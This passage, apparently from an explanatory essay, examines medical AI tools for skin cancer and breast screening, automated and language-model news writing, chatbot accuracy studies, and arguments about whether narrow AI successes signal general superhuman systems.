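The dermatologists were doing only part of their job, however. In a clinic they can also feel the lesion, ask how long it has been changing, compare it with the patient's other moles and notice a worse one elsewhere. Every test image showed a lesion that someone had already found suspicious enough to biopsy, and each test involved only two kinds of lesion. A network could do well on these tests and still fail on a blurred photograph, a rash or a rare tumour. Susan Swetter, one of the study's authors, said that the algorithm needed "rigorous prospective validation", meaning tests on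 new patients as they arrive, before doctors could use it. Other researchers could not check the result. According to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, the Stanford team released neither its training images nor its test images.

### Why a good classifier gives so many false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions it clears. A test that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number means much without the other.

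A patient with a flagged lesion wants to know how likely it is to be cancer, which also depends on how common cancer is among the lesions tested. If p is the share of tested lesions that are cancerous, then:

chance that a flagged lesion is cancer = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 90 percent examines 100,000 lesions in each of three settings. In the first, half the lesions are cancerous, as they might be in a set of test images. In the second, 6 percent are cancerous, which is the share of urgent skin referrals in the UK in which doctors confirm cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies. In the third, people photograph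 any mole they choose, and we assume that one in 1,000 is cancerous.

| Setting | Cancers | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged lesion is cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test images | 50,000 | 47,500 | 5,000 | 90% |
| Urgent referrals | 6,000 | 5,700 | 9,400 | 38% |
| Any mole | 100 | 95 | 9,990 | 1% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. On the balanced test images, nine in ten of its alarms are right, but when people photograph any mole, only one in 100 is. Each false alarm may lead to an appointment, some anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. This is a serious problem for phone apps that people use on their own skin, many of which are much less accurate than the classifier in the example. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, cites one that found sensitivities from 0 to 97 percent.

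### Rulers, ink and skin colour

A classifier can also get the right answer for a bad reason. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so rulers appear more often in pictures of cancers. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), Akhila Narla and colleagues, including members of the Stanford team, reported that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. They did not say how large the effect was.

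Julia Winkler and colleagues measured a similar effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). Surgeons often draw around a lesion in violet ink before removing it. Winkler's team tested a commercial network, Moleanalyzer pro, on images of 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink. Without ink, the network caught 22 melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 moles. With ink, it caught all 23 melanomas but wrongly flagged 58 moles, so its specificity fell from 84 to 46 percent. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the images, the network wrongly flagged only three moles.

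The moles were the same in each version, so the ink must have caused the extra alarms. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this fault if its images come from the same clinics as the training images, because the shortcut works on them too. The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe made a comparable mistake, and some researchers expect more capable systems to fail in similar ways.

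Poor performance on dark skin probably has a different main cause, a shortage of examples. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues assembled 656 biopsy-confirmed images from 570 patients for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). They classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I, which always burns in the sun, to type VI, which never does. A network based on the design of Esteva's classifier caught 69 percent of the cancers on types I and II but only 23 percent on types V and VI.

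Dermatologists also did worse on the images of dark skin, so some of the gap may come from the doctors who label training data. When Daneshjou's team trained the networks further on some of the new images, the gap between light and dark skin closed. The gap therefore seems correctable where enough images exist, but images of skin cancer on dark skin are slow to collect because the disease is uncommon in people with dark skin.

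### DERM in Britain

The NHS already uses an AI tool that can take some patients off the urgent cancer pathway without a doctor looking at their pictures. Skin Analytics makes the tool, called DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy). After a GP refers a patient, staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of several types, choosing the more serious type if the lesion has features of two. A benign result can end the urgent referral, and the patient receives advice on what changes to watch for. If the result is cancer or a condition that may become cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

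In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years, provided the company gathers more evidence in that time. NICE's committee had at first recommended only more research, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional must check its results for people with black or brown skin. NHS England also wants patients to give informed consent, and advises hospitals to consider a second check by a clinician when they first introduce the tool. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

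In the company's data from NHS services, DERM caught 97 percent of cancers and 95 percent of melanomas. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had both a known outcome and an assessment by a recent version of the software. Two published studies compared DERM with dermatologists.

| Study | DERM: sensitivity, specificity | Dermatologists: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against doctors viewing images remotely | 94.0%, 73.3% | 97.0%, 71.9% |
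| DERM-003, against doctors seeing patients in person | 96.0%, 45.0% | 93.8%, 77.4% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. The clearest difference was in DERM-003, where DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than doctors who saw the patient. DERM's main benefit may therefore be smaller where it replaces in-person appointments. NICE also cites a study at two hospital trusts in which a second reader overturned 40 to 50 percent of DERM's decisions to discharge a patient. A human check may catch a few more cancers, but if it reverses that many discharges, it removes much of the saving in doctors' time.

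That study, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, gives encouraging evidence that DERM misses few cancers. A newer version labelled 246 of 248 skin cancers correctly and referred the other two as Bowen's disease, an early form of skin cancer. The evidence on dark skin is much more limited. Of 159 lesions on skin types V and VI, 94 had a final diagnosis, and these included only one basal cell carcinoma and one early, surface-level carcinoma. DERM referred both, but a tool that missed a third of such lesions would still catch both about 44 percent of the time.

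DERM also cannot assess lesions that are on the palms or soles, under the nails, or covered by hair. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for reasons like these. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, so the exclusion affects them more.

### DermaSensor and the American rules

In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. It shines light into a lesion and analyses how the tissue scatters the light. It then shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10 if the result is "Investigate Further". Doctors may use it only on lesions that already look suspicious, in patients aged 40 or over, and must not rely on it alone.

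Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main trial of DermaSensor. Thirty primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions with the device and then biopsied all of them. Neither doctors nor patients knew the device's result. DermaSensor flagged 214 of the 224 cancers and other high-risk lesions, a sensitivity of 95.5 percent, compared with 83 percent for the doctors. Its specificity was only 20.7 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for the doctors. It found 28 more high-risk lesions than the doctors did and raised about 450 more false alarms, or about 16 for each additional high-risk lesion found.

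DermaSensor does more than make doctors more cautious. The FDA estimates that if doctors had lowered their own threshold until they caught 95.5 percent of high-risk lesions, their specificity would have fallen to about 9 percent. In a separate study, 108 doctors judged images with and without the device's result. With it, they caught 91.4 percent of the cancers instead of 82 percent, but their specificity fell from 44.2 to 32.4 percent.

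DermaSensor was less sensitive to melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, than its overall sensitivity suggests. It caught about 98 percent of the two common carcinomas but only 24 of 29 melanomas, or 83 percent, and with so few melanomas the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 64 and 94 percent. When lesions were scanned again, negative results agreed only 46 percent of the time, which makes a single negative result ("Monitor") less reassuring. The trial's participants were 97 percent white. Patients with darker skin (types IV to VI) had a total of 12 melanomas and severely abnormal moles, of which the device caught ten and the doctors eight. According to the label, doctors should rely mainly on their own clinical concern when assessing suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients.

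For devices that dermatologists use, the FDA relaxed its approval process in 2026. Its order, in the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), took effect on 24 April and allows makers to apply through a shorter review. They must meet several requirements:

- The device must catch at least 90 percent of lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the maker can give a clinical reason for accepting less.
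- Doctors must diagnose more accurately with the device than without it.
- Tests must cover the ages, body sites and skin types of the intended patients, and the label must name groups for whom the maker has not validated the device.
- Makers must collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

In 2022, most members of the FDA's advisory panel had thought the agency needed more information about real-world use before it could set such rules. The FDA disagreed, partly because the devices only assist a trained doctor. It set no minimum specificity and asks makers only to justify their own. The omission is notable because the order relies partly on evidence from MelaFind, an earlier device that failed because its specificity was too low. It was 10 percent, and the maker discontinued the device after it led to unnecessary biopsies,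 according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Breast screening has stronger evidence because researchers have randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The Swedish MASAI trial included 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial tested AI and doctors working together.

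*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

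The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round of screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (93 women).

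Lund University, which ran the trial, announced the result as *AI support in breast cancer screening: Fewer missed cancer cases*. This overstates what the trial established. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers, and it did. The estimate was a 12 percent fall, but the uncertainty ranged from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these only as descriptive results.

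Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because sensitivity is calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers that appeared later. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity whether or not the women benefit. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening found roughly 74 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

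Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, while others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the patient. The European position paper favours early detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds could help to settle this, since they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mainly finds cancers sooner. Earlier detection might save lives, which some people count as a reason to put AI's present uses first, but MASAI did not measure deaths.

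### What happened to the radiologists

In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and the ten-year deadline falls in October 2026.

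Radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, about 48 percent higher than in 2015. European screening programmes are short of radiologists too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that their workload will grow because new guidelines recommend mammograms for more age groups. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, suggested in AJMC that AI could ease the pressure on radiologists and free them for other clinical work.

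Hinton was more accurate about reading images than about jobs. Mousa cites research in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, perform procedures, supervise trainees and discuss results with patients and other doctors. If AI cut all image reading by 44 percent, the reduction seen in MASAI, it would free about 16 percent of a radiologist's working time. A modest rise in the number of scans would use up that time, and quicker, cheaper reading may encourage doctors to order more.

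Most tools also look for only one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist who examines a chest scan for pneumonia is expected to notice a broken rib. Hospitals need evidence before they change how they work, and the MASAI trial took almost five years from its first participant to its final results, about as long as Hinton's shorter deadline. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

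### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Many of these tools depend on a doctor to catch their mistakes, which works only if the doctor stays good at the task. A 2025 Polish study raised doubts about whether doctors do. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres that had introduced software to highlight growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

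The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The researchers suspected that doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts searched less carefully without them.

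The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. The study's other figures give this objection some support. After the software arrived, doctors who used it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. A loss of unaided skill does not easily explain a lower rate with AI, especially since colonoscopy is one of the two fields where *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence that AI helps. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain both falls.

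## How well does AI write the news?

News organisations were publishing software-written stories several years before the public could hail a driverless car. The early programs put figures into ready-made sentences and made few mistakes of their own. Newspapers now also use large language models, which can write about anything but sometimes invent facts. In the summer of 2025, about one in eleven American newspaper articles showed signs of AI writing, and the papers rarely told their readers. Some people now ask a chatbot for the news instead of reading a newspaper. Chatbots made factual errors in about 5 percent of their answers in one test before the American elections of November 2026, and in nearly 40 percent in another.

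### Filling in templates

In June 2014 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, announced that software would write its short reports on company earnings. Poynter (2014) reported that AP's journalists were writing 300 of these stories a quarter, and that AP hoped to increase this to as many as 4,400. In January, Poynter (2015) reported that AP was producing 3,000 a quarter. The stories were to be 150 to 300 words long, according to The Baron's *How robots will write earnings stories for the AP*. Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures, and a program from Automated Insights turned them into sentences.

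An invented example shows how this works. Suppose Harbourside Tools made a profit of 84 cents a share last quarter, when analysts had forecast 78 cents, and its sales were $412 million, down from $430 million a year earlier. An editor has already written this template:

> COMPANY made a profit of PROFIT a share last quarter, which beat/matched/missed the forecast of FORECAST. Sales rose/fell by CHANGE percent to SALES.

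The program compares the profit with the forecast and selects "beat". It then calculates the change in sales, gets a negative number and selects "fell":

> Harbourside Tools made a profit of 84 cents a share last quarter, which beat the forecast of 78 cents. Sales fell by 4.2 percent to $412 million.

Comparisons like these can also set a story's angle. Harvard's *Automation at The Associated Press* explains that the gap between earnings and forecast shows whether a company missed narrowly or badly. But the program can't explain why sales fell, and it would leave out a chief executive's resignation unless someone had made a place for it in the template.

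For *Automated earnings stories multiply*, White interviewed Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the change. Patterson said that staff found a fair number of errors during testing and worked with the two companies to prevent them. After that, almost all errors came from data-entry mistakes. If someone typed Harbourside's profit as $8.40, the program would still report it, even though it was more than ten times the forecast.

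Patterson also said the automated stories had far fewer errors than the ones AP used to write by hand. She gave no counts, but the claim is plausible because tired people make mistakes when copying figures on deadline. AP estimated that automation had freed about 20 percent of the time its staff spent on earnings reports, and it cut no jobs.

The Washington Post built a similar program, Heliograf, and used it at the 2016 Olympics to report medal winners and schedules. Columbia Journalism Review's *Washington Post bot gets a floor exercise in Rio* (2016) quotes a Post executive who compared it to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. To catch bad data, Heliograf alerted a reporter if a score was too extreme to be possible even as a world record.

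The Washington Post's Heliograf produced about 850 articles in its first year, 500 of them on the 2016 election, according to Digiday. Most covered races the Post would not have assigned a reporter to. Programs like this could greatly expand coverage, but only of subjects for which someone already collects reliable figures, such as sport, elections and company results.

### An earthquake from 1925

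The Los Angeles Times had a program, Quakebot, that wrote a story whenever the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued an alert for a large enough earthquake. Slate (2014) described it at its best. One morning in March 2014, an earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, the journalist who had written the program. He went to his computer, found a story waiting, glanced over it and published it. He thought the whole process had taken about three minutes, and no other news outlet was faster.

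On 21 June 2017 the same arrangement reported as new a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had struck near Santa Barbara in 1925. A seismologist had told the USGS that its database gave the wrong location for the earthquake, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology corrected the entry, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). USGS software mistook the correction for a new event and emailed an alert. Quakebot turned the alert into a story, which the Los Angeles Times published and retracted 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*.

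Quakebot accurately reported the data it received, as it was designed to, but the data were wrong. A check for impossible magnitudes, like Heliograf's check for impossible scores, would not have helped, because 6.8 is a possible magnitude for California. But the alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. Few other news organisations reacted to it, and *California earthquake alarm sounded* gives the strange date as the reason. Their journalists didn't need a rule about dates to see that something was wrong, just as a novice driver doesn't need a rule to know what traffic cones are for. A programmer could have added such a rule in a few minutes if anyone had foreseen the problem.

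### Predicting the next word

A language model writes without a template. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it much as the Stanford team trained its skin cancer classifier, except that the right answer is the word that comes next in a vast collection of writing. To write an article, the software picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

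If the text so far is a headline about a flood, the likely continuations include a rainfall figure, a road closure and a quotation from the mayor, because real flood stories contain them. The same procedure works for a court case or a film review, so one model can write on any subject, but it also produces fluent falsehoods. When a figure is missing, a template leaves a visible gap, while a language model will usually put in a figure of the right kind, whether or not it has the true one.

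*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its model GPT-3, explains that, unlike a human reporter, the model had no access to the facts behind a headline. GPT-3's training also gave every word equal weight, so a wrong death toll counted no more against the model than a wrong adjective.

In an article about a split in the United Methodist Church, GPT-3 wrote that about a tenth of the denomination had left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year to create the United Methodist Church. The year and the churches are right, and the sentence reads like ordinary background in a news report, but it describes a merger as a split. When OpenAI's researchers asked readers whether a person or a machine had written the article, only 12 percent of the answers were correct.

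Developers have since connected many models to search engines, so a chatbot can read current reports before it answers. This supplies some of the missing facts, but the model can still pick an outdated page, misread a good one or credit a claim to the wrong source.

### Can readers recognise machine-written news?

The Methodist article came from an experiment on how well people could identify machine-written news. The researchers chose 25 headlines from the website Newser and had models of different sizes each write an article of about 200 words for every headline. GPT-3 had at first tended to continue the opening of a news story with replies, as if it were a tweet, so the researchers gave the models three real news articles to imitate. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and machine-written articles and judged which were machine-written.

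A reader guessing whether a person or a model wrote an article would be right half the time. Readers were right 86 percent of the time when the researchers used a deliberately bad model, 76 percent with the smallest of the ordinary models, and only 52 percent with the full GPT-3. Because longer machine-written articles might be easier to identify, the researchers repeated the test with articles of about 500 words, based on Reuters stories. Readers were again right 52 percent of the time.

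The experiment measured how natural the articles seemed. Factual mistakes can reveal that a machine wrote an article, but only to a reader who recognises them, so an article could pass as human-written with most of its facts wrong. For a newspaper, fluent prose with factual errors is worse than clumsy prose with the same errors, because the clumsiness would at least put an editor on guard.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on text from six language models for *Can Humans Tell?*. Their participants could not reliably tell it from human writing either, even when the model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In the 2020 experiment, readers were right 60 percent of the time about a model with 6.7 billion parameters, so small models have probably become more convincing, although the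 two tests differ in design.

Participants who said they knew the subject judged more accurately, while political views made no clear difference. Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 articles. Participants averaged only about two judgements each, so this finding must depend on the few who judged that many.

### How much newspaper text does AI write?

Detection software is better than most readers at recognising AI text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of them, classing a little over half of those as wholly AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and machine writing.

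These results depend on the detector, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Still, false alarms probably account for very little of the 9.1 percent. The team ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when language models can have written hardly any newspaper text, and it flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main sample would be false alarms. A competing detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98 percent of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78 percent of its AI verdicts. Russell and colleagues attribute this mostly to how each program treats mixed text, so the total is more reliable than the split between wholly and partly AI-generated articles.

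Small papers used AI much more than large ones. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent in smaller ones. Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at about 28 percent, and crime and war were among the lowest, at around 5 percent. For articles in languages other than English, mainly Spanish, the rate was 31 percent.

At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, most of the AI writing was on the opinion pages. Pangram flagged 4.6 percent of their opinion articles in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7 percent of their news articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, used AI far more than regular columnists, who hardly used it.

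Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven authors had disclosed their use of AI, so readers would seldom have known about it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Twelve allowed it under certain conditions and two banned it, one under threat of dismissal.

The researchers then looked for false or invented claims in 100 articles that Pangram had classed as wholly AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found such claims in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. The errors included fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. AI may not be responsible for the whole difference, because the papers that use it most tend to be small and probably have fewer editors to catch mistakes.

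People still write most of the news, so they may also produce most of the articles with false claims. Of 1,000 newspaper articles, about 52 would be wholly AI-generated and about 909 written by people. If the same error rates held throughout the sample, 21 of the AI-generated articles and 45 of the human-written ones would contain a false claim. These figures leave out the mixed articles, whose accuracy the researchers did not check.

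Mixed articles matter because more journalists use AI to edit than to write from scratch. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of journalists used it to edit and about a third to generate text. Even light editing can change what a sentence means. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to correct the grammar of a sentence about renting a house cheaply, it did so but dropped the word "cheap".

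In the audit, Pangram also classed every article the researchers checked in one newspaper, the Argonaut, as AI-generated. The researchers could find no details about any of its staff and concluded that its reporters were invented. Pangram identified replies in the popular advice column *Dear Annie* as AI-generated too. If it was right, readers who wrote in about their personal troubles received advice from a language model.

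### What chatbots tell people about the news

The share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. In the UK, 21 percent of adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month, according to the media regulator Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news*. Mistakes in the answers can easily go unnoticed, because only 4 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's survey said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines.

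One of the largest international tests of AI assistants' answers to questions about current affairs is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They considered whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, gave enough context and kept opinion separate from fact.

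The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing faults, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it had not made, and 20 percent had serious inaccuracies. One answer named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

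The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers but in fewer than 25 percent of those from each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. The 45 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of any particular product.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and the EBU used the study to press regulators for action. The study also had no human benchmark like those in the Waymo comparisons, so nobody knows how many of journalists' own news summaries would have failed the same criteria. The assistants did seem to be improving. According to ASIS International, 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, and the comparable figure in the new one was 37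 percent.

The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026, when the answers were a year old (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish repetition of the study produced similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026). Other tests from 2026 examined different questions, and their results are more mixed.

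In August, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. They were less likely than search engines to repeat the stories uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims then circulating online, in some cases after it had published a correction.

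Full Fact also asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were generally right, but some were out of date or changed from day to day. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Gemini made another error, one that was harder to spot, when Full Fact asked it how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total included people who had arrived on 1 August, so the answer did too. Unlike Quakebot, whose data were false, Gemini had sound data but combined them wrongly, and its precise figure gave readers no reason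 to doubt it.

Before the American elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on real questions from voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.1 percent of the answers contained a clear factual error, or 10.9 percent if misleading claims are included. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent had an error that could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

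The products again varied widely around the average. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, and Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had partly used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared the interface with the website and got similar results.

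At about the same time, Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, reported a much higher rate, with at least one factual error in nearly 40 percent of election answers from eight models. Gemini, for example, gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency that reported the figure did not say how many questions the company had asked or how it had scored the answers. Forum AI may have asked harder questions or marked more strictly, and without those details its figure is weaker evidence than the non-profit's.

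### From a program for each subject to one model for many tasks

Quakebot could write only about earthquakes. Schwencke would have needed new data, templates and rules to cover a football match. GPT-3 could write news although OpenAI had not built it to do so, and news made up a smaller share of its training data than of GPT-2's. It also correctly answered 65 percent of a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57 percent. It could correct grammar and use a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition.

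The general-purpose models that now write news articles also write software and carry out research tasks. Driving and medical imaging still mostly use specialised systems. Waymo's software drives cars and DERM assesses skin lesions, so an engineer who improves one of them improves a single product. Training a language model to program better, however, may also change the quality of the weather reports that a small newspaper produces with it.

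## Does success at such tasks show that superhuman systems are nearer?

Driverless taxis, skin cancer classifiers and earthquake-reporting programs are weak evidence that superhuman systems are near, because engineers could probably have built these tools even if superhuman systems were far off. A single language model that writes news, solves analogies and corrects grammar is stronger evidence. Direct measurements of general-purpose models are more informative still, especially of how much AI research they can do. The measured abilities rose quickly in 2026, but projections from them can differ by more than ten years, depending on which tasks and what level of reliability the forecaster considers.

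### From one task to general ability

The usual argument that success at a narrow task brings superhuman systems nearer works only if intelligence is a single quantity, so that progress on any task is progress towards all of them. In the case of driving, the argument is that driving takes intelligence, so machines that can drive have acquired some, and if machines keep acquiring it they will eventually match people and then surpass them.

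In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to assume that success at such tasks brings superhuman systems nearer. One of her examples is Watson, the quiz-show winner that Hawking and colleagues listed beside self-driving cars. IBM described Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, and wrote about it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

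A monkey that climbs a tree gets slightly nearer the moon, but it can't reach it by climbing. Dreyfus thought AI was in the same position because its programs lacked common sense. The history of the field up to the 1980s supports him. As Mitchell recounts, Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written down by specialists, failed on unfamiliar cases because the specialists had left out what they knew without thinking about it. But the comparison holds only if general ability needs a quite different method, which is disputed.

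The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related objection in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) and again in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his point that when a person does one task well, we take it as a cue to what else that person can do. This usually works with people. A dermatologist who can tell a melanoma from a mole can also explain what a biopsy is, and would notice if a photograph showed a dog. The Stanford network could only assign probabilities to skin diseases, whatever the photograph showed. It performed as well as a dermatologist but had almost none of the competence we would infer from the same performance in a person. Brooks also criticised the unexplained leap from specialised to general AI. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make*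 (2017) summarises his point: the leap may happen, but anyone who predicts it should explain where it will come from.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that this is because perception and movement evolved over a billion years, while conscious reasoning is recent. The difficulty of a task for people is therefore a poor guide to how advanced a machine is. Radiologists train for years, yet reading a mammogram may require less general ability than noticing that an earthquake alert is dated eight years in the future, an error that journalists caught and Quakebot missed.

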